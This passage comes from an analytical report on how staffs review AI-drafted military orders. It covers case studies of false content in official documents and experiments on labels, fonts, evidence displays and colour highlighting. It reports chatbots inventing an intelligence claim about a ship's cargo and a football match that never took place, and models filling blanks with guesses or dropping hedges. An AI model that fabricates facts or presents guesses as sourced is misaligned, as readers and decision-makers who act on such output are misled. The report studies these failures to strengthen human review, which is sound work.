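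Almost everything here looks settled. The units have full designations, the times are exact, and the artillery instruction agrees with the crossing time before it. Comparing the sentences with each other reveals only one small oddity. The battalion would have to average 16 kilometres an hour to the first phase line and 12 to the second, which could mean the road gets worse.

The reviewer has little basis for estimating how likely each line is to be wrong, and the draft's appearance could easily distort a guess. When ranking these claims for checking, it is safer to treat all the lines as equally likely to be wrong. Most of these checks take only a few minutes, so the reviewer can start with the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

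| Claim, most harmful first | What makes it look settled | Harm if it is wrong | Outside item and time needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRON comes before STEEL | The distances and times increase in step | The brigade's artillery could hit the battalion | Map overlay, 2 minutes | Wrong: STEEL is at 24 km and IRON at 36 km |
| Artillery may fire beyond STEEL until 0430 | It agrees with the crossing time | The brigade's artillery could hit the battalion | Fire support officer's plan, 3 minutes | Wrong: the plan uses the line at 36 km, which is IRON |
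| 2nd Battalion seizes FOX to protect the northern flank | It has the standard form of a task and purpose | The battalion goes to the wrong place | Record of the commander's decision, 3 minutes | Right |
| The battalion reaches the first phase line at 0330 | It is an exact time | The battalion arrives late and leaves the flank open | Map distance and planned speed, 4 minutes | Wrong: it arrives at 0400 |
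| The engineers come from the 9th Engineers | It is a full designation | The battalion has no engineers at an obstacle | Division's order, 2 minutes | Wrong: they come from the 6th Engineers |
| Route BLUE passes Checkpoint 7 | The number suggests a series on the map | Units misunderstand position reports | Map overlay, 1 minute | Wrong: there is no Checkpoint 7 |
| The review site is undecided | Nothing, since the draft marks it as open | Slight inconvenience | Call to the training officer, 10 minutes | Still undecided |

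At the planned night speed of 12 kilometres an hour on this road, the battalion covers the 24 kilometres in two hours and reaches the first line at 0400. According to the overlay, that line is STEEL. Artillery may fire beyond STEEL without clearance until 0430, so the leading vehicles would spend half an hour driving 6 kilometres into an area that their own guns could hit at any moment.

Correcting the names removes that danger but leaves the timing error. The battalion would reach the second line at 0500 and have 30 minutes to seize the objective instead of an hour. The calculation shows that 0330 is impossible at the planned speed. The commander has to decide how to fix this and may prefer an earlier start to a later attack, so the reviewer can't just insert the new times and sign.

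The transcript of the planning talk would help show where the inverted phase lines came from. If the plans officer said "STEEL, then IRON", the model probably swapped them. But if the officer misspoke, the transcript will match the draft and both will be wrong, so the final check for a phase line is the map.

Checking the six most harmful claims in this example takes fifteen minutes and exposes every error. But the words "to be confirmed" stand out, so a reviewer could easily spend ten of those minutes on the call about the review site and then start from the top. The remaining five would be enough to confirm the task and correct the engineers' designation. The reviewer would have found a real error and might feel that the check had been worthwhile, but would not have looked at the map.

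### How a fixed format helps scrutiny

Standard formats are still worth keeping. The reviewer could find the artillery instruction quickly because orders keep such instructions in a predictable place. The same facts would take longer to find in three pages of unstructured notes, and the reviewer might miss some of them. Comparing an order with the division's order is also much easier when both put unit designations under the same heading.

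A format also helps leaders know what to look for. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-19.4*, an older manual, recommends building the risk assessment into the order and describes leaders reviewing how well orders identify hazards and specify measures to control them. A leader who finds a river crossing in the execution paragraph can look for the corresponding safety measures and will notice if there are none.

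Subordinates also benefit, because a company commander who has read dozens of orders knows where to find the company's task, even when tired and in the dark. *Combat Orders*, an appendix to an older Army manual, explains that a battalion's standing procedures can greatly reduce the wording of an order and speed up planning. Shortening an order can therefore make it safer as well as quicker to read, as long as everyone knows the procedures it leaves out.

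Time saved at brigade level also gives other people a chance to find mistakes. In Wright's transcript, Bell said his brigade's defensive order was ready 72 hours earlier than brigades on these exercises normally publish theirs. The battalions used the time to rehearse and to build more obstacles than they had planned. In a rehearsal, the company that has to drive a route could point out that the planned travel time is impossible. Bell's account doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI, but a quickly formatted draft may get more scrutiny if it reaches the battalions sooner.

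The strongest argument for a fixed format is that it shows omissions. If an order has a space for attached units and it is blank, any reader can see that the information is still needed. This works only if the drafter leaves a space blank when the information is missing. Suppose the planners' notes lack ten facts that an order requires. A human drafter might guess two and leave eight blank, so the format would reveal eight gaps. If a model filled every space, the format would reveal none, and the order would look more complete than the human's.

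Some model drafts will still show omissions. If the tool reliably writes "not in the notes" wherever it has no source, its drafts show omissions as well as an officer's would, and perhaps better, because a tired officer may also fill a gap with a guess. An office can test this by removing a known fact, such as the engineers' designation, from a set of notes and seeing whether the tool leaves the space open. If the tool supplies a designation anyway, reviewers can't take a draft without blanks as a sign that the planning is complete.

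## Tracing how false content passed as a finished product

In three public cases, officials relied on a document containing false information, and people discovered the error only by looking outside the document. Two involve a chatbot. The third, US intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, involves no AI, so it helps separate the problems a model adds from those official documents already had. For each case, this section covers where the error entered, what made it look checked, who could have checked it, and what exposed it.

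### The report on the Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on September 18, 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

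Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarizes what CNN's sources described. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The answer combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used an AI tool again to write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and sent it out. Forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the error and the chatbot's part in it.

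The whole account comes from unnamed sources, and some parts have more support than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the number of sources for several claims.

| Claim | Support |
| --- | --- |
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
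| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |

Other outlets blur these differences. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the boarding preparations and the aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different people, which makes the most alarming part of the story look better supported. These articles all rely on CNN's sources, so reading more of them adds no independent evidence.

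The summaries also differ on who combined the secret and public information. Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot did, whereas The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave the chatbot both. If the tool searched government files by itself, the analyst may never have seen the passages behind its answer. If the analyst pasted those passages in, they were already on the screen, and the analyst could have checked the answer against them immediately.

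### What is still unknown about the ship

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the Pentagon had promoted GenAI.mil partly for its ability to format documents, but says it isn't clear whether this was the tool used. The secret signals intelligence is a reason to doubt that it was, because in September 2026 Pentagon officials still described putting the portal's models onto the secret networks as a future step. An analyst following the rules would probably have used something else.

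The cargo is also unknown, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. Without knowing the cargo, it is hard to judge how bad the mistake was. A human analyst could also misjudge high-strength metal tubes, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, but if the ship was carrying tinned fruit, the chatbot made a much stranger error. It is also unclear whether the chatbot fabricated its answer or misread a real entry in the manifest. Searching the manifest for the item would expose only a fabrication.

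TechRadar adds that there is no information about whether or how anyone checked the report before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew of the error. A supervisor may have approved the report without opening the manifest, or no supervisor may have reviewed it. The remedy would be to improve the review in the first case and to introduce one in the second.

The published accounts also don't establish why officials took a closer look when they did. If US forces always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the system worked, though late and at some expense. But it very nearly failed if the check happened only because one official was curious. The source's phrase "almost started a war" fits the second explanation better, but the source may not have known which was true.

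### The official response

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN before publication. Later the same day, an unnamed Defense Department official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats every day and remains committed to the "rigorous verification" of all intelligence (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026; the agency published the phrase in Spanish). The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, citing operational security and internal policy. The statement neither confirms nor denies CNN's account, and it does not explain what rigorous verification involves.

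Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons then asked for an investigation. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), which the Azerbaijani news agency Report had published by September 20, says that CNN obtained their letter. In it, they asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the case. They also asked about a strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data.

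The letter matters because Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and Reed is the senior Democrat on Armed Services, but it isn't independent confirmation. The senators cite "a public report" and write of "potential AI-hallucination", and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. An inspector general could confirm them by obtaining the chatbot's record of the conversation, the manifest and the list of people who approved the report.

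### Whether the format persuaded anyone

Some outlets suggest that officials believed the report because of how it looked. Ynet describes the standard report as a document military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says that officials "treated it as regular intelligence". Neither outlet attributes its claim to one of CNN's sources, so both claims are best read as the outlets' own interpretation. CNN's account supports only that the analyst used AI to put the findings into a standard report, the report circulated, and the military acted on it.

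The format could have mattered even if it persuaded nobody. A standard report goes out through established channels to people whose job is to act on such reports, while a chatbot's answer normally stays on one analyst's screen. Formatting the answer as a report gave it a much larger audience, including people who could order aircraft into the air. It also separated the answer from the original exchange, where any reader would have seen at once that the claim came from a chatbot.

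Urgency, secrecy and the gravity of the claim could each explain equally well why the report wasn't checked earlier. A ship can reach port while officials are still verifying a report about it. Some of CNN's sources also described pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. Both points could explain the analyst's behaviour, but not that of the officials who received the report.

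A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Suppose officials are 90 percent sure that the cargo is nuclear, and that missing a real shipment or boarding the wrong ship would each mean a loss of 100 units. A check would reveal any error but would give the ship a 5 percent chance of getting away. The expected loss from checking is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 units, and the expected gain is 0.1 × 100, or 10 units, so officials should check.

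The officials could reasonably skip the check in either of two cases. If an official-looking report raised their confidence to 97 percent, the gain from checking would fall to 3 units and the loss would rise to about 4.9. If instead the ship were closer to port and had a 20 percent chance of escaping, the loss would be 18 units against a gain of 10, even if the report's format had no effect on their confidence. In both cases, an outside observer would see only that the officials acted without checking.

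A more serious claim does not by itself discourage checking. If the losses from missing a weapon and from wrongly boarding a Chinese ship both double, the decision stays the same. A nuclear claim discourages checking only if officials fear the first mistake more than the second, which is quite possible in the middle of a war over Iran's nuclear programme. The calculation also leaves out the option of checking and acting at the same time. Officials can examine the manifest while the aircraft are on their way, and that may be roughly what happened.

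Secrecy can make checking impossible. Agencies restrict signals intelligence to people with a particular clearance and a need for it, so some recipients of the report may have been unable to see the intelligence behind it. Sourcing rules also let agencies send out urgent products before the full citations are ready. A recipient could have attributed thin sourcing in a nuclear warning to secrecy or haste, and would have been right about most such warnings. An investigator could separate the explanations by asking each recipient whether they had wanted to see the underlying intelligence, whether they had asked, and what answer they got.

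### Headlines and repetition in the briefs on Iraq

In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It also criticized how the agencies presented their intelligence.

The commission compared the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 with the short articles that went out each day in the President's Daily Brief and in a similar brief for a wider group of senior officials. The estimate was a long assessment that the agencies had agreed on and that recorded some of their disagreements. The commission found the daily articles "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate, although the intelligence in them was not markedly different. It blamed their "attention-grabbing headlines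 and drumbeat of repetition", which gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

Many intelligence reports can rest on very few sources. The claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, for example, came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency distributed almost a hundred reports based on his information, each with its own date and number, without establishing whether he was telling the truth.

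Repetition of this kind can mislead even a careful reader who isn't influenced by familiarity. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the factories exist, and that a report of them is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. One report raises the chance to 43 percent, and five independent reports would raise it to 98 percent. If all five come from the same defector, the right answer is still about 43 percent, and an official who reaches 98 percent has gone wrong only by counting one source as five. The illusory truth effect, which makes repeated claims feel truer, would add to that error. A note reading "same source as Tuesday's article" would correct the count, but telling officials to resist a feeling of familiarity wouldn't.

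Corrections spread less reliably than the original claims. The commission found that the daily briefs sometimes passed on intelligence suggesting weapons programmes but not the later information that cast doubt on it. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that another defector had fabricated his information, yet his reporting still contributed to the estimate in October. Curveball's reports weren't withdrawn until May 2004, after US forces had searched Iraq without finding the factories and the CIA had been able to question him directly. An agency that withdraws a false report, whoever or whatever wrote it, also has to find the later documents that used it.

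Presentation was probably not the main cause of the failure. The longer, more nuanced estimate reached the same false conclusions about biological weapons, so removing the headlines from the daily briefs would have left the worst errors in place. The commission judged the briefs by reading them and did not measure their effect on the president or anyone else. Some readers also had other reasons to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons. The findings strongly support the claim that a standard product can make weak evidence look strong, but they provide much less evidence about how far this changed anyone's decision.

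### The football match that never took place

In Britain, Birmingham's safety advisory group, a panel of the council, the emergency services and others, decided in October 2025 that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on November 6. West Midlands Police had given the group a report on the risks that referred to an earlier match in England between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, which had never taken place.

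Members of Parliament asked the force where the match had come from. Craig Guildford, its chief constable, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee on January 6, 2026, that an officer had found nothing relevant in a system police forces use to share intelligence about earlier matches, and had then searched Google for the club's last visit. He also said the force did not use AI for this work. Within a week he wrote to correct his evidence, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, and that he had learned this only the previous Friday.

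The empty search should have been a warning. If police forces normally file a report on any match that carries a risk of disorder, the lack of a report is some evidence that there was no match. The officer seems to have treated it as missing information, and a chatbot asked for missing information will usually supply an answer even when there is nothing to find.

The chief constable's belief about where the claim came from also affected how much checking it seemed to need. A search engine normally leads to a page that somebody can open, so an error from Google suggests that a website was wrong or that the officer misread it. A chatbot can supply a match for which no page exists. While senior officers thought the claim came from Google, they had less reason to suspect that it had no source at all.

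The false match was a small part of what was wrong with the report. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's evidence and reported to the Home Secretary in a letter that the government published on January 14. He found several inaccuracies and criticised the force for confirmation bias, because it had looked for evidence to support the decision it already preferred. Most of the errors concerned violence around a 2024 match in Amsterdam. They came largely not from a chatbot but from the force's account of what Dutch police had said, and the Dutch police disputed that account.

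The chatbot's invention of a West Ham match therefore didn't get the supporters banned. Removing the match would have left the exaggerated account of Amsterdam, which bore much more directly on the risk of violence. But the invented match was by far the easiest error to prove, since anyone could look up the fixtures. It gave outsiders a firm reason to doubt the rest of the report, including claims they couldn't check themselves.

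### The four questions side by side

| Question | Chinese ship, 2026 | Iraq's weapons, before 2003 | Maccabi Tel Aviv, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the error enter? | In a chatbot's answer about the cargo | In the accounts of unreliable defectors, and in analysts' judgments | In a chatbot's answer about an earlier match, and in the force's account of Amsterdam |
| What may have made it look checked? | A standard report and secret sources | Headlines, and repeated items that looked like separate reports | A specific match in an official police report |
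| Who could have checked it? | The analyst, and anyone cleared to see the manifest | The agencies that handled the defectors | The officer, or anyone with a list of fixtures |
| What exposed it? | Officials examined the underlying intelligence | Searches in Iraq and direct questioning of the source | Outsiders questioned the match, and the force traced it |

The second row is the least certain, because nobody has published testimony from readers about what reassured them. The other rows are better supported, at least for the Iraq and West Midlands cases, where official inquiries had access to the documents.

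The cases differ most in who could check the document against other sources. A list of football fixtures is public, so a journalist or an MP could find the mistake even after the police had missed it. Only people with clearance could examine the intelligence about the ship, so no outsider could have caught what they missed. Secret products therefore need more checking than public ones before they go out, although secrecy makes that checking harder.

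The two cases also called for different checks. An officer could have disproved the West Ham match in a minute. Readers of the daily briefs in Washington could not have found out whether Iraq had mobile weapons factories, even in a month, but they could have asked how many people had reported them and whether any American had met those people. When reviewers cannot verify a claim directly, they can still check how many independent sources it has.

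The section chiefs who caught the errors at Fort Polk knew they were reading a model's draft. The officials who received the ship report apparently did not, and neither did the chief constable when he first defended the invented match to Parliament.

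## Choosing how a model draft should look to its reviewer

When a unit drafts with a model, marking individual claims for reviewers is the option with the best evidence, as long as the marks are accurate. A general "made with AI" label does much less, and hard-to-read type doesn't help. Withholding the official template until people have checked the content is sensible, but that advice is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

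### Withholding the official template

Under this option, the tool produces a plain working sheet instead of a finished order. Each line contains one claim, its source and a space for the name of the person who validates it. The fire support officer signs for the artillery instruction, and the engineer signs for the bridge. The draft gets its official layout only when every line has a name.

None of the experiments below varies the template, and the closest one deliberately kept the layout the same for everyone. The argument for withholding the template until a draft has been validated is that the layout then shows again that somebody did some work. Withholding it also limits how widely a draft circulates. The false report on the Chinese ship circulated in the standard format, but people would probably have questioned a working sheet with blank spaces for names.

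Without the fixed format, reviewers would find it harder to locate items and notice missing ones. The unit can avoid most of this by keeping the usual five headings and omitting only the parts that suggest approval, such as the issuing headquarters, serial number and signature block. Classification markings have to stay.

The main drawback is waiting for people. If eight officers each validate a share of the order and one is asleep or on the road, the whole order could be late. The unit can reduce the delay by naming deputies and by sending subordinate units the validated lines early.

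The method fails if officers sign lines they haven't checked just to get the order out, because the template is then as misleading as before. Asking them to record what they compared each line with, such as "map overlay, 0210", makes it harder to sign without checking.

If a language model puts the validated text into the template, it may change the text after everyone has finished checking, for example by dropping hedges, as the model did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's test. Ordinary software that copies the text into fixed spaces avoids this problem.

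### Making the draft harder to read

Making text harder to read might make people more careful. Adam Alter and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those given a normal font. Alter and colleagues proposed that people mistake the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem and so think harder.

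*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, with 7,367 participants in total. People solved an average of 1.43 problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved in the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, so any benefit would be too small to be useful.

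Only the original experiment found significantly higher scores with the hard-to-read font, and its whole effect came from one problem. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard-to-read font solved that problem, compared with four of the 20 with the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-font group probably did unusually badly by chance.

Alter and two colleagues later suggested that hard-to-read fonts help only people with high ability. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this in several tests, including experiments at Yale. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, whatever the readers' skill with numbers.

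Across the four experiments that recorded time, hard-to-read type increased the average from 50 seconds to 53. At that rate, an hour's review would take nearly four minutes longer, which is almost enough time to do one of the five-minute checks in the earlier examples. Hard-to-read type also makes it easier to misread a digit in a grid reference. Some studies have found that it improves memory, but remembering a false figure doesn't help the reviewer.

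The participants were solving puzzles and had nothing to look up, so the results don't directly show whether officers would open the map more often. But there is little reason to expect that they would, and a unit should use the clearest type it has.

### Labelling the draft as AI-generated

A label costs almost nothing and gives the reviewer a fact worth having, but studies disagree about how much it changes what readers believe.

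*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their own willingness to share them. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a label saying "false". The AI label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a 2026 paper on suspicion in book reviews, cites 13 further experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust.

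Labels seem to have less effect on how much a text persuades people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with one, although 97.8 percent of those who had the label remembered it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that flattered its users. A basic AI label made no detectable difference to how people saw the chatbot, while warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust in it.

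The label's effect also depends on what readers think it means. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant AI had improved the wording, others that it had written a first draft, and others that it had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only for the last group and for people who received no explanation. Labelling the Fort Polk orders "AI wrote the first draft" would be accurate, but it might not make anyone more sceptical.

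A label can still be useful if it leads to more checking. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) measured this. Forty people read short news articles with no disclosure, one line about the use of AI, or a paragraph on what the AI had done and how editors had reviewed it. After each article, they could spend a token to see its source. They checked least often without a disclosure and most often with the detailed one, but only the detailed one lowered their trust. The one-line disclosure therefore seems to have increased checking without lowering trust.

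That result needs a larger test. All participants read the articles without disclosures before those with them. They also wrongly believed their tokens were limited, so some may have saved tokens for the later articles. A token revealed only the source's headline and the news organisation's logo. In interviews, participants said they had checked mainly because a topic interested them, and that trust was a secondary reason.

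Labels also become less useful as models write more of a unit's documents. If every draft has a label, it can't help a reviewer decide which draft or line to check. If only some drafts have one, the unlabelled drafts may look safer than they are. Researchers call this the implied truth effect and first found it with "false" labels on news. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews the earlier research, the effect persists even after people learn how the labelling works. So if someone pastes a model's paragraph into an unlabelled annex, it could get less scrutiny than if the unit used no labels.

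### Discounting accurate text

A label can also cause the opposite error, in which a reader rejects something true. Suppose a commander will reroute a convoy if the chance of an ambush is above 50 percent, and an accurate report puts it at 55 percent. If an AI label leads the commander to lower that estimate to 45 percent, the convoy stays on the dangerous road.

A label that makes reviewers trust the whole draft less doesn't help them tell true claims from false ones, because it lowers their ratings of both. They may check more claims as a result, but the label doesn't help them choose which ones.

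### Showing the evidence for each claim

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, compared labelling a text with showing readers the evidence for it. They recruited 81 people online, excluding anyone who claimed expertise in the topics. Each person read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

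One summary was unmarked, one had an AI label, and one had a sidebar listing its sources and the number of claims verified, such as "5 / 5". Some summaries were accurate, and the others were polished fabrications with details such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China and a molecule called "Theanine-B".

| What accompanied the text | Average rating of fabrications | Average rating of true texts | Gap in favour of true texts |
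| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence display | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a mark, people rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true texts, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One participant said the texts seemed believable because they were well written. The evidence display produced by far the largest gap, lowering ratings of fabrications and raising ratings of true texts.

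In Zhang and colleagues' study, true texts with the label scored higher on average than true texts with nothing added, and lower only than true texts with the evidence display. These averages don't support their conclusion that the label made people discount accurate text.

All these comparisons are less certain because the texts also differed in topic. The unmarked true text was always about quantum computing, while the unmarked fabrications were about silk or matcha. The fabrication with the evidence display was always about matcha, and the one with the AI label was always about quantum computing. If people are readier to believe a text about tea than one about physics, some of the differences between rows come from the topic. Topic probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 4.15, but the gap's exact size is unreliable.

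The display was also always right. Zhang and colleagues set it by hand to learn how readers would respond to a correct signal. They gave true texts a full score and fabrications an empty one, so no participant saw a false claim marked as verified. The result is therefore the most such a display might achieve, and it doesn't show what happens when software makes a mistake.

### Whether software can produce accurate marks

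Zhang and colleagues also tested a working version of their score on 200 answers from a model, 41 of which another model had marked wrong. The program splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and gives more weight to reputable sites that closely match the claim. It also runs the same question through the model five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other.

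The combined score barely beat chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC, the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, was 0.535, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The web evidence alone scored 0.47 and the consistency test alone 0.60. A popular misconception can have plenty of support online, and a model can give the same wrong answer five times.

The formula suggests another problem for long documents. In simplified form, the score is

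(1 − *P*) × tanh(*S* / 5)

where *P* is the share of pairs among the five answers that contradict each other, *S* is the total support for all the claims, and tanh is a function that keeps the result below 1. A claim with one fully matching source on a trusted site adds 1 to *S*. Five such claims and no contradictions give a score of 0.76, above the 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues treat as high. But unsupported claims subtract nothing, so an order with five supported claims and 95 unsupported ones would also score 0.76. An order needs a separate mark for each claim.

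A headquarters would also have to search its own documents, because tonight's phase lines aren't on the web. The mark beside the claim could then be an extract from the division's order or the map overlay. An extract is better than a link because most participants in the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a link.

Speed is a smaller obstacle. The program took 17 to 26 seconds to produce answers that averaged under a hundred words. At that rate, a 5,000-word order would take a little over 20 minutes, and the staff could do other work in the meantime.

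Unreliable "verified" marks would be worse than none if reviewers trusted them. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and software marks 80 at random as verified. On average, eight of the errors will be marked as verified, so a reviewer who checks only the 20 unmarked claims will find two and may believe that the draft has no more errors.

### Colouring doubtful figures

Colour can direct a reviewer to particular figures without implying that anyone has verified the rest. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested this with 120 people who used a model to choose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. For one group, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. A second group also saw green on the remaining measurements,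 and a third saw no colours.

In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement. Only 26 percent of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red and 58 percent of those who saw both colours.

Participants with colours did better largely because they checked again. Among those who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, when the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did in the third. Without colours, only 2 of 19 asked one in either task. The colours therefore led to a good deal more checking where it was needed and little more elsewhere, which suits a reviewer short of time.

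Spatharioti and colleagues designed their experiment so that the colours would help. They gave the model the right measurements for everything except the first question of the third task, so its mistakes coincided with low confidence and asking again usually produced the right answer. In a headquarters, a model might show high confidence in inverted phase lines and repeat them when asked again, so the reviewer has to follow up by checking the map. More than four in ten participants with colours still chose the wrong car, so someone must also be responsible for resolving any figure marked red.

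### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Highlighting worked less well in a study that used a model's actual uncertainty. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Bo and colleagues chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

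One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw advice that highlighted words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw the model's reasoning without its answer and had to work out the answer from that. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when their first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice |
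| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and hiding the answer both helped people reject bad advice, but may also have led them to reject good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. That improvement was only just significant, and Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. On the jars, nothing improved the balance. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

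The trade-off depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with a model 100 times and the model is right 90 times. At the rates in the table, the reviewer would decide correctly about 64 times with plain advice but only 53 times with highlighting. Highlighting would prevent some errors by leading the reviewer to reject bad advice, but it would cause more by leading them to reject good advice. This estimate is rough, since the drop in following good advice could be due to chance.

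The participants could only keep their answer or change it, but an officer can check a highlighted travel time against the map before deciding. A false alarm then wastes a few minutes of the officer's time instead of leading them to discard a good answer.

Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements, while Bo and colleagues highlighted any improbable word. A word may be improbable just because the model could have phrased the sentence in several ways, so a unit that uses highlighting should restrict it to names, numbers, times and places.

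### Judging before seeing the model's answer

In some designs, people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. The experiment by Bo and colleagues can't show whether this helps, because every participant did it. The researchers included the step partly because they thought participants who saw the advice immediately would rely on it too much.

Having people answer before they saw the advice didn't solve the problem. On the logic questions, they were right 36 percent of the time alone and 46 percent after seeing the advice, but they could have reached 62 percent by always choosing the better of the two answers. On average, their confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about whom to trust than after a right one.

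Having reviewers answer before they see the draft is more promising when their answer comes from a source outside it. An officer who measures a route and calculates that it will take two hours has already checked the draft's "90 minutes" before seeing it. A guess from memory is a much weaker check, and nobody can guess the code name of a phase line. For details like that, the most a reviewer can do at first reading is ask whether each one is right. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, asking this stopped repetition from increasing belief in a statement.

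Calculating first takes several minutes per claim, so it suits only the few claims that could do the most harm. It fails if the officer miscalculates and trusts the wrong figure over a correct draft. When the two figures differ, someone else should redo the calculation.

### A recommended sequence for an order

The following sequence fits the roughly ten hours the Fort Polk staff had left after the first draft. No test with officers reviewing real orders supports any of the steps, so "tested" here means tested in experiments with civilians.

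| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Before opening the draft, an officer calculates the timings and plots the positions that would do the most harm if they were wrong. | Reasoned |
| 2. The tool produces a working sheet in clear type under the five usual headings, with a blank wherever it has no source. | Clear type tested; the rest reasoned |
| 3. One line at the top states that a model wrote the draft and nobody has validated it. | Tested for checking, but with only 40 people |
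| 4. Each claim has the matching extract from the division's order, the overlay or the planning transcript beside it. | Tested for belief, with a display that was always right |
| 5. Names, numbers, times and places without a matching extract appear in red. | Colour tested, with marks arranged to fall on errors; this use of it reasoned |
| 6. Named officers check the most harmful lines first, whatever their colour, and record what they compared them with. | Reasoned |
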